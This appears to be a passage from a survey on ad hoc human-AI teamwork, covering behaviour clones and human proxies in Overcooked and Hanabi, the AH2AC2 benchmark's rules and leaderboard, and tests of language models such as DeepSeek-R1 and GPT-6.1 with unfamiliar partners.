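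Carroll and colleagues saw an extreme case when they tested a planner, a program that searches for the best sequence of actions given a model of its partner. To make the search manageable, they had the clones always take their most probable action. The planner did well when its model was an exact copy of its partner. But when it used the practice clone as its model and played with the proxy, the pair often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and scored little or nothing.

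A clone with no memory that always takes its most probable action will do the same thing whenever the same situation returns. If its partner is equally predictable, the two will repeat the same moves until time runs out. A rule that detects a cook stuck in one place would miss two cooks who keep moving back and forth. The Hanabi clone can't get stuck in such a loop, because every turn uses up a card or a hint token, so no position comes up twice.

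### Clones that stand still

Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, trained a clone to work in many different kitchens. Paired with a copy of itself, it began the first tasks, then got stuck, and delivered no soup in any of the five test kitchens. Its training data came from a simulated person, a planning program that waited at random on half its steps. Real players wait about as often, because the game runs too fast for them to act usefully at every step. The clone also had a harder task than Carroll and colleagues' clones, since it received the full state of the kitchen without hand-made features.

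This failure did not show up in the loss. On records from the test kitchens, the clone that delivered nothing had a loss of 1.60. Yang and colleagues trained another clone by starting from a self-play agent's network and adjusting only the last layer. That clone did deliver soups, but its loss was almost the same, at 1.61. The first clone's loss was low because it gave too much probability to waiting, which was the right answer about half the time.

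A simple calculation shows how little these losses reveal. Imagine a formula that ignores the kitchen and always gives 50% to waiting and 10% to each of the other five actions. If people wait on half of their steps, its loss is

0.5 × ln 2 + 0.5 × ln 10 ≈ 1.50

which is lower than either clone's, assuming that the published figures use natural logarithms as is usual. A researcher who chose a partner by this measure alone would prefer the formula, which can't cook at all.

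The rule for choosing actions can make the problem worse. An uncertain clone that gives waiting a probability of 55% in every situation will still move on 45% of its steps if it samples actions according to their probabilities, but it will never move if it always takes the most probable action.

A clone that stands still is a poor partner for training as well as for testing. Yang and colleagues found that agents trained with their stuck clone did worse with the simulated person than agents trained by self-play, which involved no human-like play. Researchers can also repair weak clones with reinforcement learning, which the next section describes.

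### Training with one clone and testing with another

An agent that practises with a clone and then scores well with a similar clone may have learned how people play, or only how clones play. Carroll and colleagues faced this problem when an agent trained with their practice clone scored higher with the human proxy than self-play agents did.

Clones also act more randomly than self-play agents, so practising with one takes an agent into a wider range of situations. This could explain the benefit even if the agent learns nothing specific about people. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely to be the main cause, partly because agents trained with a population of partners should have had the same advantage but did no better than self-play agents. This check is fairly weak, because each population had only three agents, all with the same kind of network.

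Training the two clones on separate games partly solves the problem, because the agent never trains with the proxy and so cannot succeed by memorising its responses. The planner relied on exact knowledge of one clone and failed with the other, which shows that the two differed. Carroll and colleagues also trained agents directly with the proxy, to see how well an agent could do if it had trained with its test partner. These agents generally scored higher than those trained with the practice clone, which would not happen if the clones were interchangeable.

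But using separate games does not remove weaknesses built into both clones. Both see the same 64 features, have no memory, and take a random action when stuck. An agent could learn to keep pushing forward in a narrow passage until the practice clone jumps aside. This would also work on the proxy, which follows the same rule, but a person might push back. Carroll and colleagues thought the practice clone was probably closer to the proxy than to a real person, and the agent's advantage was smaller in their trial with people.

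Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, were stricter. They also trained a test clone on held-back human games, but they used it only to compare agents that had trained with simulated partners and no human data. If an agent had practised with a clone, the researchers tested it only with people, because such agents "can easily exploit this metric". I think this is right, because an agent that has never trained with a clone has had no chance to learn the weaknesses that clones share, though it can still do well with one for reasons that would not carry over to people.

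Liang and colleagues also object that a single clone covers only part of the range of human play. They placed recorded games on a map that puts similar styles of play close together, and the clone's games filled only some of the areas that people's games did. The map came from the model they were proposing as an alternative, so this result is not independent evidence, but it is consistent with what would be expected from a single network trained on many people without information about who was playing.

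A more convincing test would use proxies that differ from the practice clone in more than their data. Researchers could use each person's games to train either the clone or the proxy, but not both, give the proxy a different kind of network and different features, and recruit its players elsewhere. They could also train several proxies and report the agent's score with each. If an agent did well only with proxies built like its practice partner, it would probably have learned the clone's habits.

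## Stronger human proxies and the AH2AC2 challenge

Self-play, in which a bot practises with copies of itself, could teach a clone bot to recover from its errors, but it could also replace the clone's human habits with private conventions. Dizdarević and colleagues therefore trained clones through self-play but penalised them for departing from the original clone's behaviour. The resulting human proxies are the test partners in the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge (AH2AC2), a Hanabi benchmark with a public leaderboard, introduced in 2025.

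### The games behind the proxies

The proxies learned from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games played on hanab.live. The players followed the H-Group conventions, which the site's community publishes and teaches. Dizdarević and colleagues point out that these conventions are not a single strategy but a collection of techniques that players combine according to their skill. The games therefore vary in style, but they all come from one community.

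They also leave out the worst results. The lowest score is 1 in the two-player games and 2 in the three-player games, so no team lost all its lives, which would have scored 0. The average score is 23.09 for two players and 22.94 for three. Fukushima and Puphal used a separate sample of 425 two-player games from the same website, which averaged 18.52, and about one in five of those games scored below 13. The proxies therefore imitate hanab.live players in games that mostly went well.

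Dizdarević and colleagues released 1,858 two-player and 1,221 three-player games, 3,079 in all, for entrants to train on, and reserved another 858 and 221 as a hidden test set. The public games differ slightly from the full collection. The two-player ones average 23.37 points, 0.28 more than the whole set. With a standard deviation of 2.16 points, the standard error for a random sample of 1,858 games would be about 0.05, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The shortest public two-player game lasted 52 moves, while the shortest in the full collection lasted two, so some filter probably removed unusual games.

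The public games carry no player names or codes, so an outsider cannot tell how many people played them or whether any players were bots. Bots are a concern on hanab.live. Fukushima and Puphal removed games with known bots from their own sample, leaving 598, then checked for suspicious accounts, which cut the sample to 425.

### Self-play with a penalty

The researchers trained the clones in much the same way as the 2021 Hanabi clone. They chose two clones for the two-player game and two for the three-player game, and trained a proxy from each by minimising

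L(θ) = (1 − λ) · L_IPPO(θ) + λ · D_KL(π_BC ‖ π_HP)

Here π_BC is the original clone, which stays fixed, and π_HP is the proxy, which starts as a copy of the clone. The proxy's parameters are θ, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the strength of the penalty.

The first term makes the proxy better at Hanabi. IPPO stands for independent proximal policy optimisation, a standard self-play algorithm in which each player learns from its own view of the game and treats its partner as part of the surroundings. For each action taken in a practice game, the algorithm estimates the advantage A, which is how much better the action turned out than the player expected. It also computes r, the action's new probability divided by its old one, and tries to raise the average of

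min(r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where "clip" keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The proxies used ε = 0.2. Suppose that a hint had a probability of 10% and turned out well. Raising the probability to 12% improves the objective, but going further brings no extra gain until the program has played new games. This stops a few lucky games from changing the policy too much. (The formula above is something to maximise, so L_IPPO has to be its negative for the combined loss to make sense.)

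The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the proxy has moved from the clone. In a situation h it is

D_KL = Σₐ π_BC(a | h) · ln [π_BC(a | h) / π_HP(a | h)]

summed over all possible actions a. It is zero if the two policies give every action the same probability. Suppose that the clone plays a card with probability 60%, gives a hint with 30% and discards with 10%. If the proxy changes these to 80%, 15% and 5%, the divergence is about 0.10. If it changes them to 89%, 1% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.78, mostly because it has almost given up a hint that the clone often gives. The proxy can strengthen a preference cheaply, but abandoning something the clone often does is expensive.

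With λ = 0, the proxy would train by ordinary self-play, and with λ = 1, it would only copy the clone. Dizdarević and colleagues used 0.3 and 0.2 for the two-player proxies and 0.1 and 0.15 for the three-player ones. At 0.2, the penalty has a quarter of the weight of the self-play term, and at 0.1, a ninth.

The penalty applies in every position that comes up during self-play, including some that no person ever reached. The clone's probabilities in those positions are little more than guesses, but the penalty still pulls the proxy towards them. The proxy can learn to recover from a bad position only if the extra points it gains outweigh the penalty for disagreeing with the clone.

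### What the repair achieved

Each agent below played 5,000 games with copies of itself. The clones' averages come from subtracting the reported improvement from the proxy's score.

| Proxy | Clone's average | Proxy's average | Clone's zero-score games | Proxy's zero-score games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-player, first | 19.6 | 22.55 | 11.42% | 0.10% |
| Two-player, second | 19.0 | 22.97 | 17.70% | 0.04% |
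| Three-player, first | 5.2 | 20.88 | 75.82% | 0.34% |
| Three-player, second | 7.3 | 21.21 | 66.02% | 0.20% |

The three-player clones lost all their lives in about 71% of games on average, and their proxies did so in 0.27%. This difference accounts for nearly all of the improvement. In games with nonzero scores, the clones averaged about 21.5 points and their proxies about 21.1. The comparison is rough, since the clones may have survived mainly when the deal was easy. But it suggests that the clones could already score well when they didn't lose all their lives.

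The repair made the proxies worse at predicting people's actions. On the hidden two-player test games, the clones' most probable action matched the human player's 67% of the time, compared with 63% for the proxies. On the three-player games, the clones matched 51% of the time and the proxies 44%.

Several actions are often reasonable, so a proxy's move can still be humanlike when it differs from the human's choice. The human's choice was among the two-player proxies' four most probable actions, out of 20, in 95% of cases. For the three-player proxies, it was among the top six of 30 in 87% to 88% of cases. However, the agents that most needed repair moved furthest from the human records.

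### How strong the penalty should be

To test the effect of λ, Dizdarević and colleagues trained a new two-player clone and eight repaired versions that differed only in λ. The clone scored 19.53 on average when paired with a copy of itself.

| λ | Perfect games out of 5,000 | Zero-score games | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 143 | 0 | 32.7% |
| 0.01 | 247 | 0 | 43.3% |
| 0.08 | 1,351 | 0 | 57.1% |
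| 0.13 | 1,599 | 0 | 60.5% |
| 0.20 | 1,821 | 0 | 63.4% |
| 0.30 | 1,564 | 3 | 65.6% |
| 0.50 | 1,280 | 21 | 66.3% |
| 0.70 | 1,166 | 113 | 66.8% |

The agent trained without a penalty never lost all its lives in self-play, but it predicted only a third of human moves, compared with the clone's 67.4%, and the clone scored worse with it than with a copy of itself. Self-play results alone would not have revealed either problem. A small penalty of 0.08 restored most of the lost accuracy. At 0.5 and above, the agents stayed so close to the clone that they again lost all their lives in some games.

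No single value of λ is best on every measure. The agent with λ = 0.13 had the highest average score, 23.42, while the one with λ = 0.20 had the largest number of perfect games, and accuracy kept rising up to λ = 0.70. The two-player proxies' weights of 0.2 and 0.3 are sensible compromises. The three-player weights are less well supported, because Dizdarević and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat the experiment with three players. The three-player proxies also have the lightest penalties and started from the weakest clones.

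### The rules of the challenge

Entrants may build their agents using any of the 3,079 public games, or no human data. The limit is meant to encourage methods that need little human data, since few activities have 100,000 recorded games to learn from. It is hard to enforce because the logs on hanab.live are public, as Fukushima and Puphal's separate sample shows. An entrant could collect many more games, possibly including some from the hidden test set, so the challenge depends on entrants being honest about the data they use.

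The entrant then registers the experiment and receives a key that works for only one evaluation. Without this rule, a team could submit 20 versions of an agent and report only the luckiest, or adjust its agent to the proxies after each attempt.

The proxies stay on the organisers' server, and agents play with them through an online interface, so entrants can't train with the proxies or search their parameters for weaknesses. The interface sends an agent only what a player in its seat would see, so the agent can't look at its own cards.

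Each evaluation consists of 1,000 games for each number of players, divided evenly among the seating arrangements. Playing many games reduces the effect of lucky deals. If an agent's scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, which is plausible for one that sometimes loses all its lives, its average over 1,000 games has a standard error of about 0.25 points. Changing seats prevents an agent from doing well only because it always moves first.

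In the three-player game, the entrant's agent fills one seat in some games and two in others. Its score therefore combines how well it plays with two proxies and how well it plays with one proxy and a copy of itself. An agent with strong private conventions might do better in the games with its copy.

The leaderboard shows the mean and median under strict scoring. Reporting both is useful because two agents with the same mean can fail in different ways.

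In an optional second task, the agent predicts what people did in the hidden test games. At each turn, it sees what the human player saw and gives every action a probability. It then continues from the move the person made, even if it predicted another. The score is the cross-entropy loss, as in clone training, and lower is better. This task directly tests whether an agent has learned how people play and, unlike the first task, does not depend on the proxies.

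### How human are the proxies?

Dizdarević and colleagues tested the proxies by pairing them with the original clones. One three-player clone averaged 7.19 with copies of itself but 18.92 with two proxies. A version of the proxy trained without the penalty averaged 6.93 with the same clone. The test can therefore detect an agent that has drifted from the clone's conventions, and the proxies passed it.

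But each proxy began as a clone, and training penalised it for departing from that clone, so high scores when the two play together mainly confirm that the penalty worked. If the clone had learned a human convention incorrectly, the proxy could have inherited the error and the pair would still score well.

The prediction results are better evidence because they use real human moves but, like a clone's loss, they cover only positions that people reached. The researchers also split the data by game rather than by player, so the same person may appear in both the training and test games. This could make the proxies look more accurate than they would be with new players.

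A further check compared the proxies with people on two measures of behaviour from Canaan and colleagues. In the two-player data, people gave a hint on 47% of the turns when they could, and the two proxies did so on 45% and 48%. Information per play was 0.44 for people and 0.43 and 0.44 for the proxies. In the three-player data, the proxies' figures were also within 0.03 of the human ones.

These matches are close, but the measures are too broad to show much. Canaan and colleagues' own bots often chose different actions even when they had similar values on both measures. Dizdarević and colleagues do not report the measures for an agent trained without the penalty, so readers cannot tell whether the measures would detect an agent that plays unlike people.

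The researchers also reviewed one 66-move game between proxies and judged that 88% of the moves followed the H-Group conventions. They describe the mistakes as human-like because most came from applying the wrong convention. Late in the game, one player had been told to play a blue 3 but did not play it for three turns in a row. The 88% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often people follow the conventions by the same standard, since it could be typical of an average player or poor for an experienced one.

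All of these checks compare the proxies with the clones or with recorded games, and none has a person play with a proxy. Dizdarević and colleagues say the ultimate validation requires such games and leave it to future work. They suggest comparing people's scores and experiences when playing with proxies to those when playing with other people.

The proxies also offer little variety. There are only two for each number of players, both made from the same games by the same method. They score about as well with each other as with copies of themselves, which Dizdarević and colleagues take as a sign of compatible strategies. By Bard and colleagues' check for partner diversity, the second proxy therefore adds little to the test.

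### The first leaderboard

The AH2AC2 announcement gives these results as the initial leaderboard. The last two rows are reference scores that were not subject to the data limit.

| Agent | Two-player mean | Two-player median | Two-player prediction loss | Three-player mean | Three-player median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 | 1.33 | – | – |
| Best response to a clone | 19.41 | 20 | 10.82 | 11.89 | 12 |
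| Fictitious co-play | 14.01 | 16 | 3.52 | 11.55 | 6 |
| Other-play | 13.91 | 19 | 7.81 | 12.87 | 18 |
| Repaired clone | 12.76 | 15 | 0.96 | 14.03 | 16 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 14 | 12.60 | 6.34 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with conventions | 9.91 | 0 | – | 14.62 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 0 | – | 14.38 | 18 |
| Clone | 2.12 | 0 | 0.86 | 3.31 | 0 |
| Proxies together | 22.76 | 23 | 0.54 | 20.86 | 21 |
| Best response to a full-data clone | 22.59 | 23 | 5.00 | 18.80 | 19 |

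The clone learned from 1,000 public games for each number of players. The repaired clone is the same agent after self-play with a penalty. Fictitious co-play trains an agent with a large group of self-play agents and weaker versions of them saved earlier in training. Here the group had 36 agents, each at four stages of training, for 144 partners.

Off-belief learning had the best two-player score without using any human data. The same level of agent scored 16.76 with the 2021 clone bot, over four points less than with the AH2AC2 proxies. The proxies are more reliable than that clone and learned from players on another website, and either difference could explain the gap. Off-belief learning has no three-player score because Dizdarević and colleagues did not have a trained three-player agent.

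Other-play and fictitious co-play have almost the same two-player mean, but other-play's median is 19 and fictitious co-play's is 16. Other-play usually did well with the proxies, but its mean is much lower than its median, which suggests that the team lost all its lives in a substantial number of games. Fictitious co-play's typical game was worse, but its results were probably less extreme. This difference might matter to a person choosing a partner, and the means alone don't show it.

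Predicting people and cooperating with their proxies were different skills. The clone had the lowest prediction loss of any entry that kept to the data limit, but the worst score in play. The best response to a clone came second in play with a loss of 10.82, while an agent that gave all 20 actions the same probability would have a loss of about 3.0 (the natural logarithm of 20). Agents trained to maximise their score often put nearly all their probability on one action, which makes the loss very large when that prediction is wrong, so a high loss doesn't show that an agent is a bad partner.

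### Can a little human data help?

Dizdarević and colleagues conclude from the leaderboard that existing methods cannot make effective use of small human datasets, since off-belief learning beat every method that used one. But the entries also differ in their networks. The best-response entry used a simple network with no memory of earlier turns, which is a serious handicap in Hanabi, while off-belief learning used a network with memory.

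The self-play entry is a fairer comparison because it used the same kind of network and the same main training settings as the best response. Self-play scored 10.16, while the best response, which trained with a clone built from 1,000 human games, scored 19.41. With three players, the scores were 6.34 and 11.89. The self-play figures come from a single training run, but differences this large suggest that a small dataset can help a great deal.

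Training the clone on the full collection of games raised the score further. A best response to that clone scored 22.59 with the two-player proxies, nearly as much as the proxies score with each other. But this agent had an unusual advantage, because its training partner learned from the same games as the clones used to build the proxies. Its score may partly reflect habits that those clones share but people lack.

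The repaired clone shows that the method used to build the proxies works less well with little data. Self-play with a penalty raised the small clone's two-player score from 2.12 to 12.76, still ten points below the proxies. The repaired clone predicted 40% of human moves correctly, compared with 63% for the proxies. Because the penalty can only preserve conventions that a clone has already learned, it doesn't make up for those that a small clone missed.

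Several of the weaker entries could probably do better, so their low scores are weak evidence against the methods themselves. Forkel and colleagues found that networks without memory need a much larger reward for randomness than networks with memory before separately trained agents become compatible. The challenge's self-play entry used a network without memory and set this reward low, at 0.01, and the 36 agents behind fictitious co-play were trained the same way.

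### DeepSeek-R1 and later work

DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons in text before it answers, took part without any training on Hanabi. At each turn it received the rules, a description of the current position and its teammates' latest actions, and a list of legal moves. One version also received a written summary of the basic H-Group conventions, which raised the average score in the two-player game from 5.43 to 9.91. Even with the conventions, the median score was 0, so the team lost all its lives in at least half of the games.

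With three players, DeepSeek-R1 with conventions had the highest mean of any entry, 14.62, but its 0.59-point lead over the repaired clone is not secure. Because of limited time and resources, the model played only 100 games instead of 1,000. If a quarter of those games scored zero and the rest averaged 19.5, the standard error of its mean would be about 0.8 points, which is larger than the lead. The leading off-belief agent was also missing from the three-player game.

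The published three-player prompt contains a mistake that may have affected the result. Its summary of the game's components lists three hint tokens and eight lives instead of eight hint tokens and three lives. Other parts of the prompt give the correct limits, so the model had contradictory information about how much risk it could take. The prompt also told the model to play a card only when certain it was playable, although the conventions often call for an educated guess. A better test would correct the prompt and run the full 1,000 games, preferably with newer language models.

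Fukushima and Puphal later replayed all 1,858 two-player games in the challenge's public data, reproduced every recorded score, and used the games to check findings from their own hanab.live sample. They also trained clones on these games and found that the clones lost some rarer human conventions, but they did not test the challenge's proxies. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), a paper on language models that play Hanabi, lists the games among existing datasets.

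Better agents are also available to test with the proxies. Forkel and colleagues trained three-player off-belief agents that average 24.47 points across training runs, and self-play agents that score about the same. Testing these agents with the three-player proxies would fill the largest gap in the leaderboard and show whether agents that are almost perfectly compatible with each other can also work with partners that learned from people.

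## Language models with unfamiliar partners

A language model can play a cooperative game without being trained on it if a researcher describes the position in words and asks for a move. DeepSeek-R1 played with the AH2AC2 proxies this way. The same model can do well or badly depending on what the prompt includes, so the prompt is part of the test conditions.

### What the prompt supplies

Most tests give the model the current position as text, usually with a list of legal moves. Many send a fresh prompt every turn, so the model has no information about earlier turns except what that prompt includes. In Hanabi, for example, it cannot use a hint from two turns ago unless the prompt records it. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) used fresh prompts with 13 models so that differences in how they handle long inputs would not affect the comparison.

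The program that connects the model to the game can also affect the result. Fukushima and colleagues paired GPT-5.4 and four other language-model set-ups with a version of a rule-based Hanabi bot. The connecting program could not read 548 of the models' 52,686 replies as moves, so it discarded a card each time. The bot could not distinguish these discards from ones the model had chosen.

Researchers can also write conventions into the prompt, as Dizdarević and colleagues did for one version of DeepSeek-R1. The test then measures how well the model follows written conventions that its partners are known to use. For most unfamiliar partners, no such written description is available.

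Whether a test counts as ad hoc teamwork depends mainly on the partner:

- A copy of the same model makes the test self-play, even if the two copies run in separate conversations.
- Another company's model is an unfamiliar partner. If both models receive the same strategy instructions, though, their designers have in effect agreed on something beforehand, and the test is closer to zero-shot coordination.
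- A bot or a person is an unfamiliar partner, provided that the model has not practised or arranged anything with them.

These distinctions are slightly less clear for language models, because their training data probably includes Hanabi strategy guides. A model may have learned some of a human partner's conventions even if the prompt doesn't include them.

### Three prompts for Hanabi

*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* tested 17 models from 2024 and 2025, using prompts named after characters in the Sherlock Holmes stories:

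- Watson gives the position, the discard pile, the other players' cards, and what hints have directly told each player.
- Sherlock adds a list of the colours and ranks that each card could still have after the hints so far. It also gives general strategy advice and asks the model to calculate probabilities before it moves.
- Mycroft leaves out the list. The model writes its own notes about what each player knows and receives them back on its next turn.

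Separate instances of the same model played every seat. Each model played ten deals at each team size from two to five, and teams that lost all their lives kept the points they had scored. Generally, models that reason at length before answering averaged more than 13 points, and the others averaged less than 10. The best models averaged about 15 to 18. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025 and are several generations behind those of late 2026.

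The Sherlock prompt helped nearly all the reasoning models but lowered the scores of all but one of the non-reasoning models, which often ran out of lives sooner. Four of the best models also played with the Mycroft prompt and scored lower than with Sherlock: o3 by about 1.2 points, Grok-3-mini by 2.1, and o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro by about 3.7 each. Part of a Sherlock score therefore comes from the game program's bookkeeping, which people playing at a table have to do themselves.

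DeepSeek-R1 averaged 14.2 when playing with a copy of itself using the Watson prompt, but 5.43 when playing with the AH2AC2 proxies without written conventions. The prompts also differed, and AH2AC2's strict scoring alone could explain much of the gap, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of an unfamiliar partner.

### One stronger player in the team

*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* also put one Grok-3-mini in teams otherwise made up of o4-mini, using the Mycroft prompt. Across the four team sizes, teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3 points, teams of Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9, and the mixed teams scored in between. In the five-player game, where Grok-3-mini took only a fifth of the turns, it raised the score by about 1.7 points.

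The paper contrasts this with agents trained by self-play, whose scores collapse with unfamiliar partners, and concludes that cross-play improves smoothly with model ability. A single pair of models is weak evidence for that conclusion, and there is a simpler explanation for the result. A separate check found that both models often lost track of what players knew about their cards, o4-mini more often than Grok-3-mini. If teams lose points mainly through such mistakes, replacing one player with one that makes fewer of them will help even if neither model has learned to interpret an unfamiliar partner's play.

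In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) criticise the paper for using elaborate prompts that independent developers would be unlikely to share, for supplying deductions, and for letting teams keep their points after losing all their lives. The second criticism does not apply to the mixed teams, because the Mycroft prompt supplies no deductions. But all the players had the same detailed instructions for keeping notes.

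### The comparison with human scores

*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* compares its models' scores with those of 80,699 human games logged on BoardGameGeek, a website for board-game players. The best model at each team size scored roughly at the lower quartile, higher than about a quarter of the human games.

In this comparison, people played with other people and the models played with copies of themselves. No game had a person and a model on the same team, so the results do not show that the models play well with people. Hanabi agents trained by self-play also score highly with their copies, but many fail with unfamiliar partners.

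The comparison favours the models even as a measure of skill. The figures use the best of 17 models at each team size, with the Sherlock prompt's deductions. The models also kept their points when they lost all their lives, whereas people following the published rules would have recorded a score of zero.

### Training a small model on Hanabi

The same paper trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on records of larger models' games. Imitating games by o3 and Grok-3-mini raised its score by about 21%. Reinforcement learning, with another language model's ratings of possible moves as the reward, raised it much more. With the Sherlock prompt, the score rose by 7.5 points, or 156%, which implies a rise from about 4.8 to 12.3. With the Mycroft prompt, it rose from about 1.7 to 8.3. Both final scores were roughly three points below o4-mini's.

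Much of this gain probably came from learning to play the game at all. In one opening turn before training, Qwen3-4B reasoned that it could not play any card because every stack was empty, although any 1 can start a stack. After the imitation training, it gave hints about 1s early and played them.

The trained model also did better in a different game, in which ten players have to guess numbers that add up to a hidden target. Its win rate rose from 61% to 73% in one set of 200 games and by a similar amount in another. But its partners in both games were copies of itself, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would do better with unfamiliar partners.

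### A maze with free conversation

In Hanabi, partners cannot discuss what their hints mean. *The Collaboration Gap* tested 32 models on a maze task without that restriction. Two agents each receive a copy of the same six-by-six maze with about half of the squares hidden, and the two copies together give the complete map. The agents must agree on every move before making it, and they can write to each other however they like for up to 50 turns. Another model then reads the conversation and extracts the agreed route.

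The score is (a − b)/a, where a is the length of the shortest route from start to goal and b is the distance remaining from the last valid position. A pair that stops two steps from the goal of an eight-step maze scores 0.75. A pair that ends further from the goal than it started gets a negative score.

Each model first solved mazes alone, once with the full map and once with both half-maps. About half the models were nearly perfect with the full map, and about a third did significantly worse with the half-maps. Almost all of them did worse again when they worked with a copy of themselves. The drop was especially large for several small models that were distilled from larger ones, or trained on the larger models' outputs.

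Copies failed partly because they did not share a convention. In one conversation between two copies of Grok-3, the first gave the row before the column, and the second read the column first. The start was at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5), which are the same in either order, so neither copy detected the mismatch. Agents trained together by self-play would usually have settled on a shared convention during training. Two copies of a language model have the same parameters but may still adopt different conventions in a given conversation.

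When two different models were paired, the result depended on which wrote first. The pairing of o3 with the weaker GPT-4.1-mini averaged 0.77 when o3 started and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did. As the first writer, o3 set out a coordinate system, described its map and asked for the missing squares, but when it replied to GPT-4.1-mini it tended to copy its partner's looser style and plan one step at a time.

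Unlike in the Hanabi test, a mixed pair's score did not always fall between those of its two members. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1-mini each did better with a copy of itself than with the other. Grok-3-mini scored high with most partners, partly because it challenged wrong moves instead of accepting them.

A single opening message from o3 greatly improved the results of two weak models, although o3 had seen only half the map and could not have given them the route. The later o3 joined the conversation, the less it helped.

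Two players in the maze can talk freely and agree to give the row first, while two Hanabi players with different conventions have to work out the difference from each other's moves. The maze task still counts as ad hoc teamwork, because the players make the agreement after the task has begun. But it measures how well they notice that they need an agreement and propose one. A model could be good at this and still misread a partner who cannot explain their signals.

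### Guessing a partner's code in 2026

Hayler and colleagues gave newer models the cat-or-dog game, in which Alice can signal with the light or pay 5 points to remove the barrier. The models could not talk to each other. Suppose that Alice thinks Bob will read the light as she intends with probability p, and that he always guesses. Signalling then beats the certain 5 points only if

10p − 10(1 − p) > 5

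or p > 0.75. With a stranger, p is about one half, so Alice should remove the barrier. The table shows how often three 2026 models did so, depending on how much reasoning the researchers allowed.

| Model | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

More reasoning helped these three, but some smaller models did worse with it because it more often led them to assume that a shared code existed. Newer models were not always better either. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the barrier far less often than GPT-5.2.

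The models' explanations show what went wrong. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro recognised that any code would be arbitrary, but then decided that "on" naturally meant cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, found it equally natural that "on" meant dog. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made the results worse. GPT-5.2 then removed the barrier about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so the signal carried no information.

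Hayler and colleagues then added a short principle to every player's prompt, which was to avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention. Four models (Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2) played five games in every pairing. Pairs of different models averaged about 2.9 points without the principle, but every pair scored 5 in every game once it was added. Replacing the principle with examples of good coordination in other games gave an average of about 4.8, but some pairs still did badly.

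This is zero-shot coordination, since every designer has to adopt the same text. A person who has never read the principle may not follow it. The principle can also make agents too cautious. In a ten-round version of the game, where partners have time to establish a code, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 points with a copy of itself and GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7. With the principle, both took the safe 5 points in every round and finished with 50.

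In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) ran a clearer test of ad hoc teamwork with a still newer model, GPT-6.1. The model played a version of Overcooked in which two cooks must agree on one of three recipes without talking. It played five games in a row with each partner, a trained bot it had not encountered before.

GPT-6.1 succeeded in every game with bots that stuck to one recipe, and in 89% of games with bots that adapted to it and could make every recipe. When each bot could make only some of the recipes and GPT-6.1 had to find out which, its success rate fell to 33%. It learned during play, with its success rate rising from 16% in the first game with a partner to 46% in the fifth.

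An agent that Biswas and colleagues had trained with adaptive bots reached 77% in the same setting. It picked up one ingredient and waited to see how its partner reacted before choosing a recipe. It had an advantage because it was tested with the same kind of partner it had trained with. Still, the comparison suggests that GPT-6.1 was better at leading a partner who could follow than at finding out what a partner could do. Biswas and colleagues also tested their agent, but not GPT-6.1, with 25 people.

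### Language models in place of people

A language model can also play the human's role in the test. Unlike a clone bot, it needs no recorded games, and a line in the prompt can change its style. In *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026), GPT-5-mini played three kinds of partner, prompted with an agreeable, extraverted or neurotic personality. The paper's own training method averaged 186.9 points with these partners, and the best of three earlier methods averaged 158.6. The paper justifies the design by citing earlier evidence that personality prompts lead to distinct patterns of decisions. That evidence supports using the prompts to vary the partners, but a neurotic prompt may not produce the mistakes a nervous person would make.

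Justus and Baber (2025), in *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates*, compared language models used as stand-in teammates with people. In their game, two hunters can catch a stag together for 5 points each or settle for a hare worth 1. They showed the models 15 positions in which 30 people and two expert judges had already chosen a target, and measured agreement with the experts by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.60, Mixtral 8x22B 0.58, and the human participants 0.07.

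I think this result counts against using language models as proxies for ordinary players, although Justus and Baber take it as support for using them as human proxies. The models chose much as the experts did, unlike the participants, so an agent trained or tested with these models would meet partners far more consistent than most people. Adding "You are risk averse" or "risk seeking" to the prompt shifted the models' choices, which gives some variety. In a second check, the researchers compared the models' paths across a small grid with those of ten people and judged them similar, but only by eye.

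Newer models have passed a somewhat better check in a game where one player shows a card to indicate which of the partner's cards is the target. When no card resembles the target, people tend to show the odd one out. Hayler and colleagues paired four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that the models used the same strategies as people in an earlier study and did about as well. The researchers sampled each kind of situation only three times per pairing, and no person played with a model.

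It is also easier for a language model to match people's choices in single decisions than to stand in for a person over a whole game, during which people get tired, learn and change their minds. A stronger check would be to compare how several agents rank with language-model partners and with human partners, as Wang and colleagues did with their generated partners in Overcooked.

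## Whether scores with proxies predict scores with people

A score with a human proxy can support three different claims about people:

- People will score about as much with the agent as the proxy did.
- Methods that score higher with the proxy will also score higher with people.
- An agent that fails badly with the proxy will also fail badly with people.

A proxy can rank agents correctly without predicting their scores with people. If a proxy earned exactly half as many points as people with every agent, for example, every score would be wrong but the ranking would be right. A proxy could also identify a very poor agent but rank three good ones in the wrong order. Papers on new training methods mostly need the ranking to be right, because they use proxies to argue that one method is better than another.

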